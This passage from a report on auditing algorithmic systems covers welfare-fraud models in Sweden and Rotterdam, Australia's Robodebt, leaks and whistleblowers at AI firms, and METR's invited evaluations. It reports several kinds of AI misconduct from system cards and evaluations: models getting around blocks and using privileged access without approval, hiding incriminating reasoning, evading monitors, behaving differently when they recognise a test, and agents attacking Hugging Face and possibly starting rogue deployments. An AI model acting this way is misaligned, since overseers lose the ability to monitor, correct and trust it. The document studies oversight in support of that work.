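The data covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017 and recorded whether it found a mistake in each person's application. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. Lighthouse Reports used the random cases to estimate how many of the year's 977,730 applicants belonged to each group and how many in each group had made mistakes. It used the model's cases to count how many people the model had flagged correctly and incorrectly. It then subtracted the correct flags from the estimated total of mistakes to estimate how many the model had missed.

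| Comparison | How much likelier the model was to select the first group | How much likelier it was to wrongly flag the first group | Group whose flags were more often right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Over 1.5 times | Over 1.7 times | Men, by a factor of 1.08 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | Almost 2.5 times | 2.4 times | Foreign background, by 1.20 |
| No degree and degree | 3.31 times | Over 3 times | No degree, by 1.19 |
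| Below and above median income | 2.97 times | Over 3 times | Below median, by 1.09 |

The last three rows resemble the COMPAS dispute. Among people who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were far more likely to be flagged than those with a Swedish background, yet flags on people with a foreign background were correct more often. An official could defend the model with Northpointe's argument.

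That defence fails for women. The random sample showed that women made no more mistakes than men, and the model's flags on women were also less reliable. Without the random cases, the agency could have pointed to the many women whose mistakes it had found, even though it would have found so many because the model sent more women to investigators.

The risk of being wrongly flagged differed between groups but was small in all of them, because the model selected only about 0.5 percent of applicants. The data were seven years old when the findings appeared in 2024, and the reporters could not combine traits to study, for example, women with a foreign background. They had no access to the model and could not tell what had caused the disparities.

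Random sampling does not correct a bad definition either. The agency based its estimate of fraud on a random sample of applications. Caseworkers found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2 percent of them. The agency classed any application with two or more such days as fraud, although nobody had checked whether the parents meant to cheat. By that rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with errors were fraudulent. With a threshold of four days, the share would have been just over 6 percent.

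The agency also had its own fairness test, which the model would have passed. The test's first step flagged a group only if its share among the people selected was at least double or at most half its share in the random sample, or differed by more than 30 percentage points. Lighthouse Reports calculated that a model could select nearly four times as many women as men without failing. The agency did not dispute the reporters' analysis, but argued that being wrongly selected was no disadvantage because a human investigator always made the final decision.

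Sweden's privacy regulator, IMY, opened a case in June 2025, citing the Lighthouse article in its *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*. The welfare agency stopped using the model while the case was open. It said it wanted to assess whether the model complied with new European AI rules, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. IMY then closed the case without deciding whether the model had been lawful, as its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) records.

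### The case for querying a live system

With black-box querying, an auditor can test a system before it has affected anyone, choosing the inputs, repeating them and trying extreme cases. Cen and Alur argue that every meaningful audit needs at least this much access, mainly because training data, code and design documents do not determine how a system will behave. Two models trained on the same data can behave quite differently, so only the finished model provides direct evidence of its behaviour. Cen and Alur compare querying to crash-testing a car.

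They add that querying does not require a company to reveal its code or data, and that an auditor can apply one standard test to many systems, even after a developer changes a model's design. Querying also suits AI better than it suits people. To test a company's recruiters for discrimination this way, an auditor would have to assemble them all and ask them to judge made-up applications, and the recruiters could hide their prejudices. An AI system can answer thousands of such queries, and Cen and Alur consider the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how it would behave in practice.

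For a fixed scoring model like Rotterdam's, that is a strong argument, because the model gives the same score whether a reporter or an official enters a person's data. The auditor still has to be sure that the answers come from the model in use, and the cheating developer in Goyal and colleagues' experiment did not guarantee this. Frontier models raise further difficulties.

### Failures too rare to find

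Some failures would be unacceptable even if they were extremely rare, such as an AI agent sabotaging a computer network. Suppose a model fails at a constant rate *r* and an auditor runs *n* independent tests. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for a small *r* gives approximately

*r* = 3/*n*.

If *n* tests produce no failure, an auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand clean tests rule out rates above roughly 1 in 330. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean tests. A model that failed at that rate would fail about 100 times a day if people gave it ten million tasks a day.

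OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, reports a simulation of the model's use on more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. The company found some failures, including cases where the model used privileged access without clear approval. If it had found none, that would have ruled out a failure rate above about 1 in 18,000.

The formula also works only if the tests resemble real use, and few safety tests do. Testers usually pick situations where they expect trouble. A clean result on those tests is more reassuring than a clean result on the same number of ordinary tasks, but nobody can convert it into a failure rate for real use.

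Astra's results depended heavily on which situation OpenAI tested. In one test, OpenAI checked whether a model would try to get around a block after a second AI system had just stopped an action. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5 percent of runs and Astra never did. In a similar test, where the obstacle was a warning or an access restriction in the working environment, Sol looked for a way around it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. An outsider who had seen only the first test might have concluded that Astra respects restrictions.

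Six days after publishing the report, OpenAI rightly added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

### Too many uses and too many versions

Testing a general-purpose model on a representative sample of its uses would better estimate how often it fails, but nobody has a full list of those uses. COMPAS was used for one task, and ProPublica could obtain the scores of everyone in the county who had been assessed. A frontier model may be used both to write software and to advise patients, and companies keep connecting it to new tools. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box results depend on how the auditor designs the queries. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

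Querying a product from outside also tests all its parts together. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request because the model declined it or because a separate filter blocked it. The difference matters if a thief could steal the model and remove the filter. OpenAI switched off its outer safeguards for many of the Astra tests, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

Frontier models also change faster than anyone can gather outcomes. ProPublica's analysis needed two years of follow-up, and Broward County was still using COMPAS when it was published. A two-year study of a chatbot might describe a product the company had already retired. Even a test just before release can be out of date. When the UK AI Security Institute examined GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a method that defeated the safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer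 reports that the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had only the company's word that the new safeguards worked.

Some harms, such as the attack on Hugging Face, leave records soon enough to be useful, and companies can search their logs for smaller incidents. OpenAI's simulation comes close to an outcome analysis because it starts from real coding tasks done by staff. In that simulation, Astra produced about 53 percent fewer serious warning flags than Sol.

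But those flags also have a missing-label problem. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by examining the model's reasoning traces. According to the same report, Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its traces, and it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to. A fall in flags could therefore mean less misbehaviour, less visible misbehaviour, or some of both. Other tests, in which OpenAI measured what the model did, support the first explanation. To separate the two, investigators could closely examine a random sample, as the Swedish agency did, and include sessions that raised no flag.

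That would not help with the most serious dangers, such as an AI system escaping human control, because a company cannot wait for enough cases to calculate a rate.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A welfare model cannot do this, but a language model can detect clues such as an artificial scenario or an oddly convenient opportunity to misbehave. If it then behaves differently, the test does not measure what it will do in ordinary use.

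*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest, which suggests that the ability grows as models improve.

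Such measurements depend on which models are used and what question they are asked. Li and colleagues found that records produced by Anthropic's Claude models looked more like real use to every judge, whichever company had made the judge. They also found that a question that helps one model recognise real use can leave another close to guessing. Because they asked the models directly, their scores measure what models can recognise when prompted, not how often a model considers the matter unasked.

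There is evidence that a model's belief about whether it is being tested affects its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research that altered a model's reasoning about its situation. When the researchers suppressed this reasoning, the model misbehaved covertly more often. When they introduced the thought that it was being tested, it did so less often. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the belief themselves and the behaviour changed as a result.

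Recognising a test could also raise a model's measured failure rate. Li and colleagues note that a model might misbehave because it recognises that nothing real is at stake, or deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities. An auditor therefore can't assume that the true failure rate is somewhat higher than the measured one. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which ran eight experiments on 37 models with publicly available weights, warns that safety claims drawn from benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured.

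Evaluation awareness has kept at least one outside evaluator from reaching a verdict. Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found no serious misconduct. But the model often wrote that it might be in a test, so Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without many more experiments, according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*.

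In that case the model at least stated its suspicions. OpenAI now tracks how often its models reason about how they will be graded or monitored, but it counts only what appears in the reasoning traces. The count would miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it there.

Auditors can respond by building tests from real tasks, and they can use Li and colleagues' method to check how easily models detect a given test. With access to a model's internals, researchers can also weaken the signals associated with awareness of being tested and see whether behaviour changes. These steps help, but the need for them undermines the claim that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful. Cen and Alur preferred testing AI to testing recruiters because recruiters can change their behaviour for the auditor, but frontier models may now be able to do this too.

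### Claims that output tests can settle

Output tests work best when a single example can settle the question. If a company says that its safeguards cannot be broken, one successful attack disproves the claim. Similarly, an auditor who gets a model to produce working instructions for something dangerous has shown that the model can do so, whether or not it detected that it was being tested.

Tests of outputs can also settle questions about rates when everyone agrees on the population and the measure. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit that compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access in these audits, provided the auditor knows the makeup of the applicant pool. The law concerns the tool's effects, which the auditor can count. Comparing two versions of a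 model on the same test is also useful, although a newer model may do better partly because it is better at recognising the test.

Output tests cannot settle questions about a developer's intent or diligence, as Cen and Alur accept.

How an auditor judges a claim that a frontier model is safe depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test that starts from a presumption. If the auditor presumes that a system complies with the rules, the company benefits from supplying as little evidence as possible, because only evidence can overturn the presumption. The company has a reason to provide evidence if the auditor instead presumes that the system doesn't comply. A frontier developer would find it very hard to overturn a presumption of non-compliance with test results alone, because it could not run enough realistic tests to rule out a rare catastrophe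 and its model might detect that many of them were tests. It would also have to provide evidence about how it trained and monitors the model and what has already gone wrong.

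## Leaks, accidents and whistleblowers

Evidence about how a developer trained a model, or which warnings it ignored, is mostly in its own files and its employees' memories. Outsiders have often seen such evidence only through unintended access, meaning access that the organisation did not mean to give. Sometimes an organisation releases material by mistake. In a leak, an insider passes it out without permission. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger, sometimes by leaking to a journalist. The law is much more likely to protect those who go to a manager or a regulator instead.

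Nobody can plan for access through leaks, accidents or whistleblowers. It exposes organisations that make mistakes or employ someone willing to take a risk, and those may not be the ones with the worst systems.

### Rotterdam's charts

Rotterdam refused to give Lighthouse Reports its training data and instead sent a web page of histograms, bar charts showing how often each value of a variable occurs. The charts needed only totals, but reporters who looked at the page's source code found rows of real records about individual people. The city later confirmed the mistake, said it should not have happened and reported it to its privacy officer.

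The charts alone would probably have shown how few young people were in the data, since age was one of the variables. But separate charts can't show which traits occur together in one person. Without the rows, the reporters could not have compared the real women and men in the data, and would have had to invent people for their experiments.

The rows held no names, phone numbers or postcodes, but 315 details about a person's life might still identify them. The reporters moved the data to secure storage, restricted who could open it, and consulted privacy experts and media freedom lawyers. European data protection law has exemptions for journalism, and the reporters decided to keep the data for their analysis and delete it after publication. The Pulitzer Center's teaching files for the case contain artificial data instead.

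This protected the welfare recipients, but it also prevented other researchers from checking the work against the real records, as Barenstein had done with ProPublica's.

The reporters relied less on luck to get the rest of the Rotterdam material. The city handed over the model file when it faced possible court action, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, said that Rotterdam had decided to give the reporters "maximum insight" into the model. That overstated the disclosure, because the city had deliberately left out the training data, but none of the dozens of other cities that the newsroom contacted gave as much.

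### Robodebt: what came out and what stayed hidden

In Australia, insiders and leaked papers exposed part of the Robodebt welfare scandal in 2017, and an inquiry with legal powers exposed far more in 2022 and 2023. Robodebt used no machine learning. It compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax office records. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax records usually gave a yearly total, so the system spread that total evenly over the year, a method called income averaging.

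Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging gives them an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which they correctly reported earning nothing. The system would treat that A$1,000 as undeclared income and calculate a debt. The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

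Staff could see that the notices were often wrong. In early 2017, Guardian Australia published claims by a compliance officer at Centrelink, the welfare agency, that staff had orders not to correct errors they noticed. It also reported on leaked instructions to direct people who disputed a debt to an online form. Mark Gladman, a lawyer at the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, later told the inquiry that he had raised concerns that year (InDaily, *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’*, 2023).

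The most damaging document, legal advice on the plan, stayed hidden. A second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy and had sought the advice before the scheme began. In November 2014 the department learned that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the legal magazine LSJ.

When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who examines complaints about federal agencies, investigated Robodebt in early 2017, Social Services left the 2014 advice out of its response. It relied instead on newer advice, which its legal team had written after people began questioning whether the scheme was lawful. According to Lawyers Weekly, the newer advice treated averaging as a last resort, cited no legislation or case law, and was plainly inconsistent with the 2014 advice. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report did not address whether averaging was lawful.

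Officials also released information about Andie Fox, a welfare recipient who had publicly criticised Centrelink. Both the department and the office of the minister, Alan Tudge, sent responses about her case to a journalist who was writing about her. The department said lawyers had cleared its response. The minister's office also accidentally sent him two internal briefings marked "for official use only", according to a Guardian Australia report reproduced by North Coast Voices. As in Rotterdam, a careless disclosure put a citizen's privacy at risk as well as the government's secrets.

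The Federal Court ruled Robodebt unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims in 2020. But people still did not know who had been aware of the problem. A royal commission, which can order people to testify and hand over documents, opened in August 2022 under the former judge Catherine Holmes. She issued 180 notices to produce documents and 200 to give information, heard 115 witnesses, and received more than 958,000 documents from the government. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* came out in July 2023.

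SBS reported from the hearings that Human Services had sought legal advice three times in 2015 without directly asking whether averaging was lawful. Social Services already had advice that answered this question but had not passed it on. Brown, a Social Services official, testified that the advice should have ended the proposal immediately.

Holmes also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), in a chapter she kept sealed. After questioning more than 40 witnesses, the NACC found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, partly by omitting the 2014 advice. It also found that the other official, Mark Withnell, misled Social Services staff during the preparation of a 2015 Cabinet submission.

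Anyone with a copy of the 2014 advice could have leaked it to a newspaper, and publication might have ended Robodebt years earlier. But the document alone would not have shown that Human Services never received it, or that an official later kept it from the Ombudsman. Someone had to search both departments' records and question the people involved to establish those facts.

The process was slow even with legal powers. The Royal Commission opened more than five years after the first leaks, and the NACC published its findings nine years after Wilson misled the Ombudsman.

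### What has leaked from AI companies

The best-known leaks from AI companies have exposed contracts and internal rules. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said he had not known about the threat to the shares. Piper then published company documents that allowed OpenAI to take back the shares, and Altman had signed some of these documents.

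One employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after the press coverage. A few weeks later, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter. They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

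OpenAI's code of conduct required its suppliers to offer whistleblower channels and ban retaliation. That summer, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, senators asked whether the company did the same for its own staff.

In August 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved them. The company confirmed the document was genuine, said its examples of such conversations were mistakes, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. An outsider testing the chatbots might have produced such a conversation, but could not have known whether it was a malfunction or something Meta had allowed.

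A leak in 2026 concerned the design of OpenAI's Astra model. On September 1, the news site The Information reported security concerns that a technique behind Astra would make it harder for the company to monitor what the model was doing. Eight days later, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published questions to OpenAI about how "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" would affect oversight and record-keeping. Both are ways for a model to do more of its reasoning in internal computations that nobody can read.

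### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it examined the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has not made the details public.

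The researchers replied in an open letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny being the source of The Information's story and say they do not know who was. Each also gave a separate account:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. It gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He says that talking to METR was his job.
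- Wang says that OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She says that she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies this. He was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, and says that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

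OpenAI's explanations are not fully consistent. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation when it spoke to Fortune. But in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company says the mishandling of information "went beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of the problem. METR declined to comment.

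Outsiders cannot tell whether the three broke rules that a reasonable company would enforce or OpenAI used minor breaches as a pretext. The researchers' complaint that nobody knows what is allowed does not depend on the answer. They say that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still being written while Korbak worked on it, and that his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If safety researchers hear that a colleague lost his job over contact with an evaluator, and cannot find out what he did wrong, they have good reason to tell evaluators less.

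### What protects an insider now

The main protections differ in whom they cover and what those people may report.

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can act | In force since January 2026 |
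| EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | Anyone who learned of a breach through their work, including contractors | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, the authorities or, in limited cases, the public | Applies from August 2026 under the Act's timetable |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees; a version proposed for the annual defence bill adds contractors | A "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a breach of law | The company or the government | Not law |

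Sayidali and colleagues criticize the high threshold in California's SB 53, which counts a safety risk as catastrophic only if it could involve more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed the range of employees who qualify for protection. The law does require large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

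The EU rules cover more people and can protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the public is in imminent danger. But the directive protects reports of breaches, so an employee worried about something dangerous must be able to connect it to a duty in the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

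The US bill would remove that difficulty. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment the protections' best chance of reaching a vote. They point out that federal law already uses the "substantial and specific" standard, but only for government employees. Private-sector workers mostly have to show that they were reporting a particular kind of wrongdoing.

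Congress has not passed any of this. Other AI bills had no timetable for a vote in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Senators were still fighting over an unrelated part of the defence bill in mid-November (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*).

Even a broad right to report is of little use if an employer can invent another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. The EU directive helps by shifting the burden of proof. Once a whistleblower shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that the two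 were unconnected. SB 53 also shifts the burden, but only after the employee has shown that the report contributed to the harm.

Neither of the big document leaks fits SB 53 well. Exit agreements and chatbot rules do not pose a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, and the leakers went to journalists, whom the law does not list as recipients. It does not list outside evaluators either, so it would not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR even if he had used them to raise the alarm. He does not say that he did. He says he was doing assigned work, which whistleblower law was not designed for.

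### The case against relying on leaks

Lateness is a weaker objection to leaks than to most other means of oversight. Robodebt's insiders spoke up years before the Royal Commission existed, and Blumenthal was asking about Astra's design within days of the first report. A sceptic can still argue that leaks come too late to be a basis for oversight. The public got a full picture of Rotterdam's algorithm only six years after its deployment and two years after the city stopped using it. Feathers adds that even when journalists expose a system, the information does not reach the people who need it fast enough.

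A more serious problem is that leaks are partial. The person who leaks chooses what to release, and may not have seen the rest. Meta's document showed what its chatbots were allowed to say to children, but not how often they said it. When the 13 AI employees published their letter in 2024, the newsletter Platformer responded with an article headlined *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024). Readers of a leak also can't tell whether another document would change its meaning. A reporter with a leaked file usually can't request that document or come back a year later to see whether anything has improved, as an auditor can.

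Leakers also risk losing their jobs. In 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers who had worked on safety, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. Woo and Palazzolo reported the dismissals in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, but could not establish what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner says he had earlier received an official warning for sending the board a memo about the company's security, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI #8*. Oversight that depends on people risking their careers will get less information than the public needs, and it will get the least from employees with visas, young families or few savings.

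These are good reasons not to make leaks the main form of scrutiny. But the other forms, unlike leaks, require the examiner to know what to ask for. Lighthouse Reports could request Rotterdam's training data because every model of that kind has some. An auditor hired to test OpenAI's models in early 2024 would have had no obvious reason to ask for the paperwork that departing staff signed. Yet that paperwork affected how far the auditor could rely on former employees, because anyone who had signed it stood to lose a lot of money by speaking frankly.

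The reply has limits. A thorough auditor would ask for a chatbot's content rules even without a leak. The Ombudsman did ask for Robodebt's legal advice, but needed a way to make officials answer the request.

Even when a leak or public incident raises a question, someone still has to obtain the answer. After OpenAI disclosed its agents' attacks in July 2026, Representative Greg Casar asked the company on August 10 to release the logs. OpenAI's reply on August 31 did not include them. Two days later, Casar's office published a second letter calling the response insufficient (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). A single congressman can only request records, whereas Holmes could order the Australian government to produce its files.

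### The companies' case for confidentiality

Rotterdam's welfare office lacked some of the reasons AI companies have for punishing leaks. A rival or hostile state could use details of a model's design, and the rules that forbid employees from sending those details to a journalist also forbid sending them to a spy. Aschenbrenner himself warned in his memo that OpenAI was not protecting its model weights and algorithmic secrets well enough against espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. Companies also need staff to discuss problems candidly, and staff who expect their doubts to appear in a newspaper may stop writing them down. OpenAI made a version of this argument when it defended the October dismissals, saying that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

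Some of the best evidence for the companies' side comes from the dismissed researchers, who say that The Information's story damaged their own efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to models that nobody can monitor. The leak alerted the Senate to a danger, but it may also have made it harder for people inside the companies to reduce that danger.

This argument justifies strict rules about weights, model designs and confidential negotiations. It is a much weaker justification for secrecy about exit agreements or what a chatbot may say to a child, where the main risk of disclosure was embarrassment. It also gives a company no reason to leave its safety staff unsure which conversations are allowed. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In an internal memo the company gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote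 that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with their recommendations.

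## Access by invitation from the company

Under invited access, an organisation chooses whether to let outsiders examine it, whom to admit and on what terms, and it can end the arrangement. The outsiders may see far more than a leak would contain and can ask follow-up questions, but they depend on the goodwill of the people they are examining.

### The penalty for openness

The government investigations show what an organisation risks by opening up. Lighthouse Reports contacted dozens of cities about their welfare algorithms, and only Rotterdam handed over its complete model. The city then became the centrepiece of the exposé. Readers learned how much its model penalised migrant mothers and people with poor Dutch, while cities that gave less, some of which may have had worse models, avoided that kind of analysis.

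Rotterdam's cooperation was not entirely voluntary, because the city faced possible court action. Amsterdam came closer to volunteering. It cooperated from the start, and the articles that followed described a well-meaning city that had tried and failed to build a fair algorithm. The reporters did nothing wrong in either case, since they could analyse only what they had. But an official elsewhere who read both stories would have had good reason to turn down the next request.

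Refusing access also has a downside for an organization, though a smaller one than granting it. Sweden's welfare agency refused to give reporters access to its model, but they exposed it anyway. Their findings rested on old data, however, and the privacy regulator never ruled on whether the model had been lawful.

The penalty for openness would shrink if people treated a refusal as a bad sign. An organisation with a sound system would then want to show it, and each one that did would make the others look worse. Welfare offices face little such pressure, because claimants can't move their claim to a more open agency and seldom know which agencies refused. AI companies compete for customers, staff and the trust of governments, so they might gain more by inviting scrutiny, but they also have more valuable secrets to lose.

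### METR's early reviews

Anthropic began with a limited invitation. In 2025 it wrote a report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low risk of sabotage, and it asked METR to review the argument. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes two months of work with an unredacted draft, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, and test data that the public had not seen.

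METR also gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning traces. If it had, the model might have learned to leave plans to misbehave out of its traces without giving them up, and clean traces would be weak evidence of good intentions. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the traces. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

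This exchange is one of the best arguments for invited access. Testing the model's outputs would not have revealed the mistake, and a leaker would have had to know that it mattered. Even Anthropic appears not to have known the right answer until METR pressed the point.

In other respects the review was limited. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR had done only one interview by the time it published. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used to train the newer models. A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic review the text before publication, though the company changed nothing.

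Invited reviewers can also improve a report so much that readers never learn how weak it was at first. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published one listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. METR disclosed the change, but readers could not compare the two versions.

When METR reviewed another Anthropic report in May 2026, it avoided this problem by publishing both its original assessment and an updated one. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample and coarse questions. The company's summary had also counted a missing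 answer as a "no". Finally, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. An invited reviewer had thus published harsh criticism of its host's reasoning. But METR had not yet had to tell a host that a model was too dangerous to use, which would test the relationship much more.

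### Four companies at once

The *Frontier Risk Report*, which METR also published in May 2026, was the first of these exercises to cover several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part between February 16 and March 16. METR wrote a private report for each company. After each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

METR found that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but concluded that the agents could not yet make them highly robust against attempts to find and stop them. It expected this to change substantially within months.

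The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, some of which had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. But it also said that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and it described the reasons with unusual candour:

- Any company could leave without the public knowing, up to the point at which it approved the release of its information.
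- Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some supporting details disappeared without a note.
- METR needs good relationships with the companies. This affected both the offer of a silent exit and how readily it challenged redactions.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

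These terms make more sense given what happened to Rotterdam. A company has much less to fear from taking part if it joins alongside three rivals, can leave unnoticed and won't be ranked. But readers can't tell which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards, or whether a fifth started the exercise and dropped out.

### The pledges of September 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that summer, and in September the companies began to promise much more access. In an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. The evaluators would check that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to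 the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on September 12.

Nobody had settled what "employee-like" meant. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. On the same day, September 18, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed some in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR and Transluce in a personal capacity, set five conditions:

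1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. No frontier AI company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes payment depend on what they find.
2. A company hosts several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. Redaction has a time limit and covers only critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
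4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators have reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that they can count on.
5. Evaluators have the same access as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, apart from customers' and other third parties' sensitive data. This includes candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff.

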